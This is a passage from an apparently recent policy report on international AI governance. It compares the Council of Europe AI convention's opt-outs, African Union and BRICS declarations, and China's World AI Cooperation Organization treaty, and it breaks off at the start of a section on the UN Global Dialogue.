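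The convention applies in full to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, which includes most development of AI, Article 3 lets each party either apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks they create. Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the other measures may be administrative or even voluntary.

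The Dutch Treaty Database reproduces the three declarations made by June 2026. The EU chose to apply the convention's obligations to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. It will do so through the AI Act and plans no separate law. A European bank that uses AI to assess borrowers will therefore have the AI Act's duties, on the Act's timetable, and the convention will add little to them. The convention does, however, add an obligation to other countries. If the EU weakened the AI Act too far, it could breach a treaty, which was not a concern when it postponed the rules on high-risk systems in July 2026.

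Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" and did not specify any. If it ratified on those terms, a Ukrainian ministry that used AI to assess benefit claims would have to meet the convention's standards, as would a contractor doing so for the ministry. A private bank that used the same software to assess borrowers might face only a voluntary code of conduct. Ukraine would still have to show the other parties that its measures addressed the risks, but the convention sets no minimum for those measures.

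When Norway signed in September 2024, it declared that it would apply the obligations to private companies. The other 18 signatories, including the United States and Britain, have yet to announce their choice. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to distinguish in law, since both oblige a state to act and neither binds companies directly. In practice, the difference will depend on what the other parties accept as "appropriate".

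### The exemption for national security

Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". This exemption depends on an activity's purpose, not on who carries it out, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an intelligence agency. For example, police who use facial recognition to find a burglar must comply with the convention, but an intelligence agency that uses the same system to find a foreign spy does not have to. The convention does not cover national defence.

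A government that relies on the national security exemption must still respect international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. According to the explanatory report, any interference with people's rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. But the government can skip the convention's requirements to document a system, assess its risks and inform the people it affects. Without that information, someone under surveillance may never learn they have a reason to complain. The convention also gives no outside body the power to check whether an activity really concerns national security.

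### Who may join and who has

For now, only the Council of Europe's members, the EU and the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the convention may sign it. The table is based on the Dutch Treaty Database's list.

| Group | Signed by the end of June 2026 | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members (15 of 46) | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | None |
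| Outside states that joined the talks (5 of 11) | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | None |
| European Union | European Union | 15 May 2026 |

The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU has ratified it but is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the five. Four more signatories must therefore ratify, at least three of them members. All 27 EU countries belong to the Council, but none has signed individually. The EU has declared that the convention will apply across its territory in matters within its powers. Unless some EU countries also join individually, the three member ratifications will have to come from the 19 members outside the EU. All of these except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have signed.

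Some accounts of the convention's status are out of date or wrong. Stoyanova wrote in 2025 that no state had ratified it. That was still true in June 2026, but the EU, which is not a state, had ratified it by then. Claims that the convention has been in force since November 2025 cannot be right, because the first ratification came six months later.

The convention's membership is not yet global, although the Council's secretary general called it a "first-of-its-kind, global treaty" when the Committee of Ministers adopted the text in May 2024 (Courthouse News). *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) notes that five Latin American countries helped to draft it but none had signed by July 2025. Uruguay signed that September and remains the only one of the five to have done so. Countries that took no part in the talks, such as China, India, Brazil and Kenya, cannot sign. They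 can accede only once the convention is in force and the Council invites them. An invitation requires the consent of every party, so a single government could keep China out.

### Whether it covers catastrophic risk

The convention does not mention catastrophic harm, loss of control or frontier models, although the explanatory report lists the Bletchley Declaration among the texts that inspired the negotiators. The convention may still cover such risks indirectly. An AI-assisted attack that killed thousands of people would violate their right to life, and Article 16 requires governments to take the severity of possible harm into account. A government could reasonably cite this article to justify regulating dangerous models.

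The convention leaves governments several ways to avoid regulating AI systems. A government could leave private developers to voluntary measures and treat military and intelligence systems as outside the convention. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights. This exemption matters because a company can discover dangerous capabilities, or lose control of a model, before releasing it. The parties must, as appropriate, exchange information about risks that arise in research, but the convention requires no particular test and sets no threshold at which a developer must stop.

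The drafters came closest to addressing loss of control in the explanatory report's comments on Article 15, which covers safeguards for people affected by AI decisions. They wrote that human oversight should, where appropriate, guarantee that a system responds to its operator and has built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself". Researchers who worry about loss of control want much the same thing. However, the passage concerns systems that make or inform decisions about people's rights, and the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

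The parties could fill this gap later, since the preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. An additional agreement on frontier models would have little effect without the countries where most developers are based. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, and China is not yet eligible to join.

### The dispute over the opt-outs

Critics of the final text include the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), whose members come from national parliaments. PACE has always held that a treaty on AI should cover private actors. It also proposed limits on the national security exemption, according to *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, a summary by the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The critics worry that a government can join the treaty, gain credit for protecting human rights, and leave its technology companies and security services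 much as they were.

Defenders of the convention argue that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members. PACE itself accepted that the negotiators had to accommodate different legal and political traditions, and that this led to general and abstract provisions. The convention also prevents governments from adding their own exemptions. The only reservation it permits lets federal states limit their obligations to fit their constitutions. The United States could use this to bind its federal government while only recommending some of the rules to the states.

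The concessions have so far won no binding commitments from outside Europe. Five of the eleven non-member states that negotiated the convention have signed it, but none has ratified it, and the American government has since rejected centralised oversight of AI. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether a stricter text would have driven these states away, because the Council keeps their negotiating positions secret. The flexibility may still prove worthwhile if it eventually brings in countries without AI laws of their own, since even the weaker option would bind their public authorities.

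How much the opt-out for companies weakens the convention will depend on what the remaining signatories declare. PACE called on all Council of Europe members to apply the convention fully to private actors when they ratify. Of the two members that have declared their intentions, Norway has followed that advice and Ukraine has not.

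## Declarations by BRICS and the African Union

Most countries of the Global South cannot yet join the Council of Europe's convention, and none of them had a vote on the EU's AI Act. African governments and the BRICS group of emerging economies have written their own texts, which put access to AI and economic growth first. The three main texts appeared between July 2024 and July 2025, and none is legally binding. Two mention dangers from very advanced AI, but the governments behind them asked almost nothing of the companies and states that might cause the harm.

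| Text | Governments behind it | Aims, in order | Money promised | New bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental AI Strategy, July 2024 | The African Union's 55 members | Benefits for development; lower risks; skills and infrastructure; cooperation; investment | No sum | Several proposed, including an advisory board and an ethics board |
| Africa Declaration, Kigali, April 2025 | 52 African states | Competitiveness; leadership in ethical AI; responsible development | A $60 billion fund | Africa AI Council and a scientific panel, both endorsed |
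| BRICS leaders' statement, Rio de Janeiro, July 2025 | 11 members and 3 partner countries | A central role for the United Nations, and sovereignty; fair markets and access; sustainable development; ethics and safety | None | None |

### The African Union's strategy

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) covers the years 2025 to 2030. The Executive Council that approved it in Accra represents all 55 member states, according to Akana and King'ori in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*. The strategy's first aim is to use AI for development, especially in agriculture, health and education. Reducing risks comes second in the summary but third in the foreword, after building Africa's capabilities.

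The African Union's strategy acknowledges that the continent lacks data, powerful computers and trained staff, and that only 40% of the population used the internet in 2023, though this was double the share in 2015. Its figures for the possible gains are inconsistent. It cites an estimate that AI could add $1.5 trillion to the African economy, "or 6%" of its output, but elsewhere puts that output at about $3.4 trillion, which would make the gain 44%. It also acknowledges that evidence of AI's economic and social effects in Africa is lacking.

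National governments are supposed to carry out most of the plan by writing their own AI strategies, and six had written one by 2024. The first phase, for setting up institutions and raising money, ends this month. The main projects start in 2028, after a review in 2027.

The chapters on funding do not specify an amount. The African Union wants African governments and companies to be the main investors, so that the continent controls its own AI, but it also plans to ask development banks, charities and foreign companies for help. It proposed a regional fund for responsible AI and two conferences on how to finance it.

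The boldest proposal is an independent regional ethics board. Research groups that wanted to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies would apply to it for review. Even the EU's AI Act does not require developers to apply before building a model. But the drafters did not specify whether the board could refuse an application, and a laboratory in California would have no obvious reason to submit one, so the board would mostly review African projects, which are the least likely to be at the frontier of AI development.

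### The Africa Declaration and its fund

Ministers and officials signed the Africa Declaration in Kigali, Rwanda, on 4 April 2025. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the text and lists 54 signatories: 52 states, the African Union, and Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development. The only African Union members missing from the list are the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic. Nigeria and South Africa signed, so their absence from the New Delhi Declaration the following year does not suggest a lack of interest in AI.

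The African Union's strategy is mostly a list of recommendations, whereas the ministers in Kigali used "we shall" to promise regional data centres joined by a high-speed network, affordable computing for universities and start-ups, shared African datasets, and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI. They used softer language on governance, promising to "support" responsible national policies. CIO Africa's *Africa's AI Declaration Is A Good Start* praised the ambition but called the declaration "very, very fluffy in parts".

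The $60 billion fund is by far the largest sum in the three texts, and twenty times the target that the United Nations secretary-general later set for a global fund on AI. According to allAfrica, the fund aims to lift 11 million people out of poverty and create 500,000 jobs a year by 2030. The signatories wrote that it "will be established" with public, private and philanthropic capital, but they did not agree on who would contribute, how much or by when.

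If the 52 states shared the cost equally, each would owe about $1.15 billion, more than São Tomé and Príncipe produces in a year. Most of the money would therefore have to come from richer states or investors. Private investors want a return, which they are more likely to get from a data centre in Johannesburg than from a diagnostic tool for rural clinics in Chad. They may also want a say in how the fund operates, which would be hard to reconcile with its purpose of making Africa less dependent on others.

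The ministers endorsed an African AI Scientific Panel to advise governments on AI's risks and opportunities, and an Africa AI Council to coordinate policy at a high level. The council comes under Smart Africa's steering committee, which the African Union Commission and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, co-chair. The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI declaration at global summit* (2025) described the decision to create the council as an endorsement "in principle".

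Qhala, a Kenyan technology company, helped to organise work on the African declaration with Smart Africa and a Rwandan policy centre, and the American Gates Foundation supported the launch (Omilana (2025), in *Historic declaration on artificial intelligence launched at Global AI Summit on Africa*).

### BRICS in Rio de Janeiro and New Delhi

BRICS takes its name from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. By July 2025 it also included Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. D'Auria, who reported on the summit for the Brazilian hosts, writes that Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba, which are partners rather than members, also endorsed the AI statement. Unlike the African Union, BRICS includes China, one of the two leading AI powers.

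The BRICS leaders' statement on the global governance of AI opens with development, but its first full section concerns who should make the rules. The leaders wanted the United Nations to be at the centre of global AI governance and each country to be free to regulate AI in its own territory. The statement then covers markets and access, and sustainable development, before most of its material on ethics and safety. Its guidelines cover only civilian uses of AI.

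The leaders were more specific about present harms than the governments at the New Delhi AI summit seven months later. They called for independent audits to detect bias, protection for workers whose jobs AI changes, and tools to flag disinformation. They also worried that relying too much on AI might make people less able to think for themselves.

The BRICS leaders promised no money. They mentioned development banks in general, but not BRICS's own New Development Bank. They also did not create an organisation or give a role to the China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center in Shanghai, although *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance* (Sun, 2025) shows that the center already existed in May 2025.

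BRICS leaders addressed AI again in the joint declaration they adopted at their New Delhi summit on 12 September 2026. They promised to carry out the Rio statement and called for cooperation to widen access to AI, promote trustworthy technology and "mitigate potential risks", according to webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026). The leaders also congratulated India on its AI summit in February, whose pillars match several of these themes.

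The additions were mostly practical. The leaders welcomed principles on smart electricity grids, supported joint exercises against cyberattacks on banks, and asked their patent and copyright offices to cooperate on AI. They wanted fair payment for people whose work AI companies use, in a way that respects the needs of developing countries. The Rio statement had already included a call for fair payment and a warning that AI may misrepresent cultures that appear little in the training data.

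In October, BRICS parliamentarians repeated the call for equitable access to AI (IANS, *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI*, 2026). China will chair the group in 2027 (朱, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, 2026) and will therefore have more influence over the group's next steps on AI.

### Shared ideas

All three texts respond to the AI divide. In INSA's *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026), the BRICS countries' science academies traced the divide to the concentration of AI capability in "a few countries and firms". The African Union also looked at gaps within countries, between men and women and between cities and villages. A new data centre in a capital city could narrow the gap between countries while leaving that country's villages further behind its cities.

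The governments want sovereignty, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. In Kigali the ministers wanted "sovereign compute", meaning computers in Africa that a foreign supplier cannot switch off. The BRICS leaders put more emphasis on the right to make their own rules. A country can have either kind of sovereignty without the other. Kenya, for example, could pass a strict AI law and still run every public service on American servers.

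Fair access to computing power also means different things to the two groups. The African Union noted that only 30 countries had any of the world's supercomputers in 2023, so most African researchers need somewhere to run their programs. The BRICS leaders asked for access to "AI technology and critical components". For China and Russia, this request is also a complaint about the American export controls they have faced on advanced chips.

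Open-source models are a cheaper option, since a country can adapt one to a local language and run it without the developer's permission. The BRICS leaders encouraged open-source development partly because it lets outsiders inspect and audit the systems. The Kigali signatories promised a framework for open African models. The policy also suits China, whose companies publish many of the best open models.

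Exclusion is easiest to see in language. The African Union warned that models built mainly in English reflect the worldview of rich countries and threaten African languages and cultures. Developers need large collections of text and speech in languages such as Wolof or Amharic to build better models. But once a government publishes such a collection, foreign companies can also train on it and sell the resulting products back. The ministers in Kigali wanted both open datasets and protection for African data, but postponed resolving the conflict between the two.

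In some of their strongest language, the BRICS leaders wrote that governments must avoid duplicating efforts to govern AI "at all costs" and that the United Nations should lead. The Group of 77, the UN's bloc of developing countries, shares the view that it should lead. Later in the month of the BRICS statement, China proposed a new AI organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. African governments prefer the United Nations for practical reasons. The African Union complained that most AI meetings take place in expensive cities in rich countries, whereas African states already have missions at the United Nations and 54 of the 193 votes in the General Assembly.

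### What the texts contain on catastrophic risk

The African Union was the most explicit about existential risk. In its chapter on global governance, it recommended that its Commission lead Africa's part in debates about "future planetary and existential risks of AI". This recommendation gives the Commission a diplomatic task but places no requirements on developers.

The strategy's chapter on safety defines safe and secure AI largely as AI that intruders cannot get into. The threats it lists, taken from a British government paper on frontier AI, range from fraud and deepfakes to failures of AI in critical infrastructure and military systems. The strategy adds that AI could help to start a war if a military system wrongly predicts an attack, the government that trusts it puts its forces on alert, and the other side responds in the same way. It proposes an expert group on peace and security,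 a research centre on AI safety and an annual conference, which would help African governments to understand the risks but would not reduce them directly.

The BRICS leaders agreed to address "both immediate and long-term risks", but "in accordance with national policies and security considerations", so each government decides what to do. Their examples of misuse are fraud, cybercrime, computer attacks and data manipulation. They also wanted humans to keep "ultimate authority and oversight". This is relevant to loss of control, but they presented it as a principle of good design rather than a response to a possible disaster.

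They devoted a separate paragraph to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Under the heading of a "prudent approach", they asked researchers to develop AGI ethically and hoped that it would speed up growth in developing countries. They warned that a few actors might control it, which would deepen inequality and make other countries dependent. A safety researcher might worry instead that nobody would control it. Spreading AGI more widely would help with the first problem but could make the second worse, because more developers would have to avoid a fatal mistake.

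The Kigali signatories did not name catastrophic risk. They wrote that "safeguards must be implemented to prevent harm", without specifying who should implement them. Their preamble refers to the "foundational outcomes" of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits, which include the warning about catastrophic harm. Only three African governments (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) had endorsed that warning at Bletchley, and the passing reference to it in the preamble commits the other 49 to little.

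By the test applied to the other cases, the African Union names the risk and the BRICS leaders come close to naming it, but none of the three texts places an enforceable duty on frontier developers.

### The argument for putting development first

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have described a "development-first path" in AI governance. The case for it begins with the harm that exclusion from AI already causes. For example, a clinic that cannot afford AI that could detect tuberculosis earlier loses patients to the disease this year. The countries most harmed by exclusion had no part in building the systems that might cause a catastrophe, so it seems unfair to ask them to put the dangers of other people's technology ahead of their own needs. At the Rio summit, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said that AI "must not be a privilege for the few" (D'Auria, in *Artificial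 intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*).

A similar argument succeeded in environmental diplomacy. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments accepted "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which the countries that had done most of the damage would do more to repair it. Applied to AI, the principle would place the cost of safety on the states and companies developing the most advanced systems. In practice, a ministry with five technology specialists can improve how its hospitals use AI, but it has little influence over how those systems are trained abroad.

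The argument for putting development first is strong for countries without frontier AI developers, such as Malawi or Bolivia. It does not fit BRICS as a whole, because China and the United Arab Emirates are home to companies that signed the Seoul commitments, and their governments could impose safety duties on frontier developers now. When these governments sign a text that puts development first, they benefit from an argument that applies to other countries.

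One reply is that a catastrophe would also reach countries that build no AI. A pathogen designed with AI's help would cross borders as other diseases do, and would probably kill more people where hospitals are weakest. The African Union accepted that AI risks are "shared globally". BRICS Business Magazine's *The Indian Initiative* described the AI community as "tired of theoretical discussions about existential risks", but their fatigue does not reduce the risk.

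This reply shows that Malawi has an interest in what frontier developers do and should press them about it, which costs little. It does not show that Malawi should hire model testers instead of nurses. The 52 states in Kigali could have asked developers to share their safety tests with the new African scientific panel. The BRICS leaders could have asked China to report dangerous incidents to its partners, and neither request would have taken money from clinics.

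Governments may have held back because they fear that rich countries will use safety as a reason to keep technology from them. The BRICS leaders warned against technical standards that shut out developing economies and smaller companies. The fear is reasonable, but it is a weaker objection to duties limited to the most capable models, which hardly any developing country is trying to build. The same is true of Vance's complaint in Paris about rules that favour large companies.

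The other reply is that access without safeguards brings risk. A country that adopts a foreign model is exposed to its faults, and often has fewer specialists to find them. Many of the harms the African Union listed, such as scams, election deepfakes and illegal surveillance, become easier to carry out as AI spreads. Open models add to the risk because their developers can do little about misuse, but a government can test an open model itself and keep using it if the supplier withdraws.

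The two aims conflict less here than the general argument suggests. The BRICS leaders asked for "resource-efficient, specialized, and open" models, and a small model that identifies crop diseases in Swahili poses almost no catastrophic risk. The danger comes from publishing the weights of the most capable general models, or of specialised models that could help someone design a pathogen. A policy could support open models that pose little risk and restrict the dangerous ones, but none of the three texts makes this distinction.

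### Sovereignty and people's rights

Sovereignty protects a government from foreign companies and governments, but it does not protect citizens from their own government and may leave them worse off. A state could, for example, identify protesters with facial recognition, using its own model, its own data centre and records that the law requires companies to keep in the country. It would have the sovereignty the BRICS leaders want. It would not depend on a foreign supplier that could refuse to help, and officials could dismiss criticism from abroad as interference.

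The wording agreed by BRICS leaves room for this. The Rio statement makes its support for fundamental rights and data protection subject to national law and security, and it provides no body to which a protester could complain. The 2026 declaration, reproduced in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), promises to protect human rights "while respecting national circumstances" and the "diversity of national systems". A government accused of abuse could cite either phrase in its defence.

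The criticism applies less to the African Union. Its strategy lists unlawful surveillance of citizens among the risks of AI and calls for independent national institutions that can enforce standards and give victims a remedy. It also recommends public registers of the AI systems in use, with instructions on how to complain. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, a binding treaty that almost every African state has ratified, supports these proposals. In 2021 the commission that oversees the Charter called on governments to keep AI under human control and to make this a principle of human rights law.

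Rights-based texts have a similar weakness, since the Council of Europe's convention lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. But the convention requires its parties to provide remedies in other cases. The strategy, by contrast, does not legally require African governments to set up the institutions it describes, and a citizen whose government never did so would have to rely on the Charter and on national courts.

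## The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. China proposed it to widen developing countries' access to AI and give them a larger role in governing it. Unlike the African and BRICS declarations, WAICO rests on a treaty. Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and others have signed since. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, but by early December only China appeared to have ratified it. It gives each member a vote and requires members to pay contributions, but places few duties on them concerning AI itself.

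### From proposal to treaty

China proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Premier Li Qiang announced it at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported that China was offering training, research partnerships, shared open-source models and common standards on safety and ethics. President Xi Jinping promoted the plan at that year's APEC summit, where, as Brookings noted, the United States skipped the leaders' meeting.

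The idea for WAICO goes back to 2023, when China published its Global AI Governance Initiative. WAICO shares two of the initiative's principles, respect for national sovereignty and the view of AI as a public good that all countries should share. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, describes the organisation in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* as the result of years of work on an alternative to existing rules.

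No country formally announced that it would join until the signing ceremony, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, attended. Xi opened the 2026 conference the next day and described the new body as a response to the call of the Global South.

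Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) was premature, because the agreement establishing the organisation was not yet in force. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). That took less than four months, whereas the EU took twenty to ratify the Council of Europe's convention. On 9 November a foreign ministry spokesman still described the organisation as in preparation, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

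### The signatories

The table follows SESEC's list, which puts Russia in Asia. The dates of the later signatures come from Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
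| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

That brings the number of founding members to 37. In November, Chinese officials said there were 38 but did not name the newest. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of the 38 to approve the agreement.

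No member of the G7 or the EU has signed. Thirteen African states have, one more than endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has more than twice as many endorsers overall. South Africa is among them, though it did not endorse the New Delhi declaration. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not signed, although some commentators see WAICO as an offshoot of BRICS. Joining does not commit a government to siding with China on every issue. Georgia, for example, has also signed the Council of Europe's convention.

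According to a Chinese estimate cited by SESEC, the 37 states together have nearly half of the world's population and territory. China accounts for a large share of both and is the only signatory with several leading AI developers.

### What the agreement provides

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed the agreement article by article. Article 2 sets out four purposes: to develop AI with a "human-centric approach" and make it available to all, to cooperate in an open and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the AI divide, and to address AI's risks together.

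Article 3 restricts the organisation to civilian AI. This keeps it out of disputes over autonomous weapons, but the boundary will be hard to draw for general-purpose models, which hospitals and armies can both use. The same article lists the organisation's tasks, the most practical of which is to match supply with demand among members. If Zambia's health ministry wanted software to read chest X-rays, for instance, WAICO could put it in touch with a supplier in Malaysia or China. The organisation will also work on capacity-building and open-source AI, help members to align their rules and technical standards, and support the United Nations' work on AI governance.

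WAICO will have two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council elects its chairperson at its annual plenary session, with "due regard to equitable geographical distribution", but the agreement does not define the chairperson's powers. The Council can set up working groups and, according to SESEC, admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. SESEC describes no equivalent status for civil society, so its access may depend on the working groups.

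Members will pay annual contributions, which the Council will set using the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the United Nations agency for international mail. The Council may also consider each country's ability to pay. The postal union has ten classes and another for the least developed countries, so Laos should owe far less than China. WAICO may also earn income from its projects and accept money from other governments, international organisations, individuals and companies.

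The Council must approve any outside contribution, and the contribution may not distort the organisation's purposes. That second condition will need detailed rules to be effective. A company could give money to WAICO while hoping to sell its products through the matching platform, and any benefit it received might be hard to prove. Good rules would at least make such gifts public.

Any state may apply to join WAICO, and the WAICO Council decides on applications. This process is much more open than that of the Council of Europe's convention, which uses invitations that any single party can veto. A member can leave WAICO by giving at least a year's notice, but must still pay what it owes.

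### How the Council votes

The Council can make decisions only if at least two-thirds of all members attend. It first seeks consensus. If members have exhausted every effort to reach it, a decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members "present and voting".

With 29 members, the quorum is 20, because two-thirds of 29 is 19.3. If exactly 20 attend and all vote, a decision needs 14 votes, because two-thirds of 20 is 13.3. Magliveras puts the number at 13, but 13 out of 20 is 65%, which is less than the two-thirds majority he describes. The table gives the results for three sizes of membership.

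| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if every member votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Abstentions lower these numbers. In the United Nations General Assembly, "present and voting" covers only members that vote for or against, and the Council will probably interpret the phrase the same way. A member that abstains would then count towards the quorum but not towards the total used to calculate the two-thirds majority. If one of 20 members abstained, 19 would vote and 13 votes would be enough, the only case in which Magliveras's figure is exact. If ten abstained, seven votes would be enough, from less than a quarter of the 29 members.

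Only states that have ratified count as members, so the first votes could involve very few governments. Magliveras warns that with three members, two could meet and one could decide alone. That could happen only if the other abstained, because one vote out of two is not a majority.

His underlying concern is still justified, because China and one other government could adopt financial regulations and set the scale of contributions before most signatories had ratified. Later members could change these decisions, but would need a two-thirds majority if not everyone agreed. Signatories that want a say in the founding rules therefore have a reason to ratify early.

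China has no veto under this voting rule. If all 38 founding members ratified and voted, China would need the support of 12 others to block a decision. Its influence is more likely to come from hosting the headquarters and the money, training and models it can offer.

### Catastrophic risk

The agreement comes closest to covering catastrophic risk in its aim of collectively addressing "AI risks, challenges and impacts" while promoting safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI. This wording is broad enough to include loss of control or an AI-assisted biological attack, but it mentions neither.

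The general purpose of addressing these risks together does not create a duty to reduce them. None of the provisions Magliveras describes requires members to test models, report dangerous incidents or restrain developers. If a company in Shanghai found that its new model could help someone make a pathogen, that purpose would not oblige China to warn the other members. The organization also has no inspectorate and no penalty for a government that ignores the problem.

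Magliveras thinks that WAICO could eventually produce binding principles without a further treaty. This looks unlikely because the functions he lists concern coordination, shared practices and consensus. The Council could more easily set up a working group on safety tests, which might be useful even if its advice were voluntary.

Veronika Blablová of the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) gives one reason in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a CEIAS collection of short expert comments. She cites studies in which the safeguards of some leading Chinese models were easier to bypass, or "jailbreak", than those of comparable Western models. WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged better testing of these Chinese models, which are spreading quickly because they are cheap and permissively licensed. Its members will be among the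 main users, so they have good reason to ask for the test results.

### A voice for countries left out

WAICO offers its members a part in discussions that have mostly excluded them, and Lesotho will have the same vote as China in its Council. The G7 admits only rich countries, and developing countries had little part in writing the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich. In July Guterres argued that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". The Chinese state newspaper 经济日报, in *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), likewise called developing countries severely under-represented.

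Members can also expect practical help. Xi promised training for developing countries, cooperation centres in other regions and an AI weather-warning system, which could save lives in a cyclone-prone country such as Mozambique. Ethiopia's technology ministry presented the country's membership as a way to strengthen digital partnerships, according to *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (Addamah, 2026). Blablová adds that China may look like the steadier partner because American rules on foreign access to advanced models have changed quickly and confusingly.

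She is more sceptical about how much of this is new. On the evidence so far, she sees WAICO mostly as a container for work that China already does with individual countries. Little is known about its funding or projects. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up" for countries left behind in AI, but acknowledged its progress in helping Southeast Asia build AI capacity.

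### China's aims

Caixin Global (2026) describes the launch as a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead on global AI standards and infrastructure. Standards can bring commercial advantages. If WAICO members adopted a common format for testing medical AI, and Chinese companies already used it, their foreign competitors would have to pay to adapt. A ministry that had trained its staff on Chinese systems might adopt the format for convenience, without being pressed to. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice.

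In CEIAS's collection, Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thinks China wants open-weight models to become the world's default, which would reduce the market share and pricing power of the closed American systems. WAICO's support for open-source AI fits this wider commercial strategy. But companies that give away their weights find it hard to charge much for their models, and she doubts that Chinese developers will earn enough to keep competing. WAICO members would also have reason to worry if they had built public services on models whose developers could no longer afford to update them.

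China's political aim may be to win support in other forums. Blablová thinks WAICO could give China a standing group of partners to support its positions at the United Nations, where 38 states have about a fifth of General Assembly votes. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, expects China to use WAICO to make state control of information seem normal. He argues that WAICO would not need to replace any existing forum for this, because officials who learned China's approach there could promote it in other forums.

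This is a plausible account of how influence spreads, but WAICO has not yet trained anyone or adopted a standard. Its members also have different political systems and interests. Brazil, for example, can keep working on its European-style AI bill while taking part in WAICO, and could argue for similar protections in the Council.

Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain partnership that India joined in February 2026, began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. It had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026, according to Brookings, including the EU, Argentina, Chile and Panama. WAICO is supposed to become a permanent organisation with a treaty and a vote for each member, while Pax Silica is a looser arrangement among countries that want secure supplies. Pax Silica has more definite funding plans, however. In July the State Department invited applications for three projects,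 worth between $1 million and $50 million, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports to speed up shipments of chips and minerals. Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO places safety duties on the developers of frontier AI. Countries can take part in both, and Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

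## The United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual United Nations meeting that all 193 member states may attend. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, nine days before 29 states signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Supporters of voluntary cooperation, rights-based rules and putting development first all spoke there. The Dialogue has no power to make rules, but it has its own panel of 40 experts to provide evidence. One of the panel's leaders told the UN's news service that science cannot rule out catastrophic harm from AI.

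### The mandate

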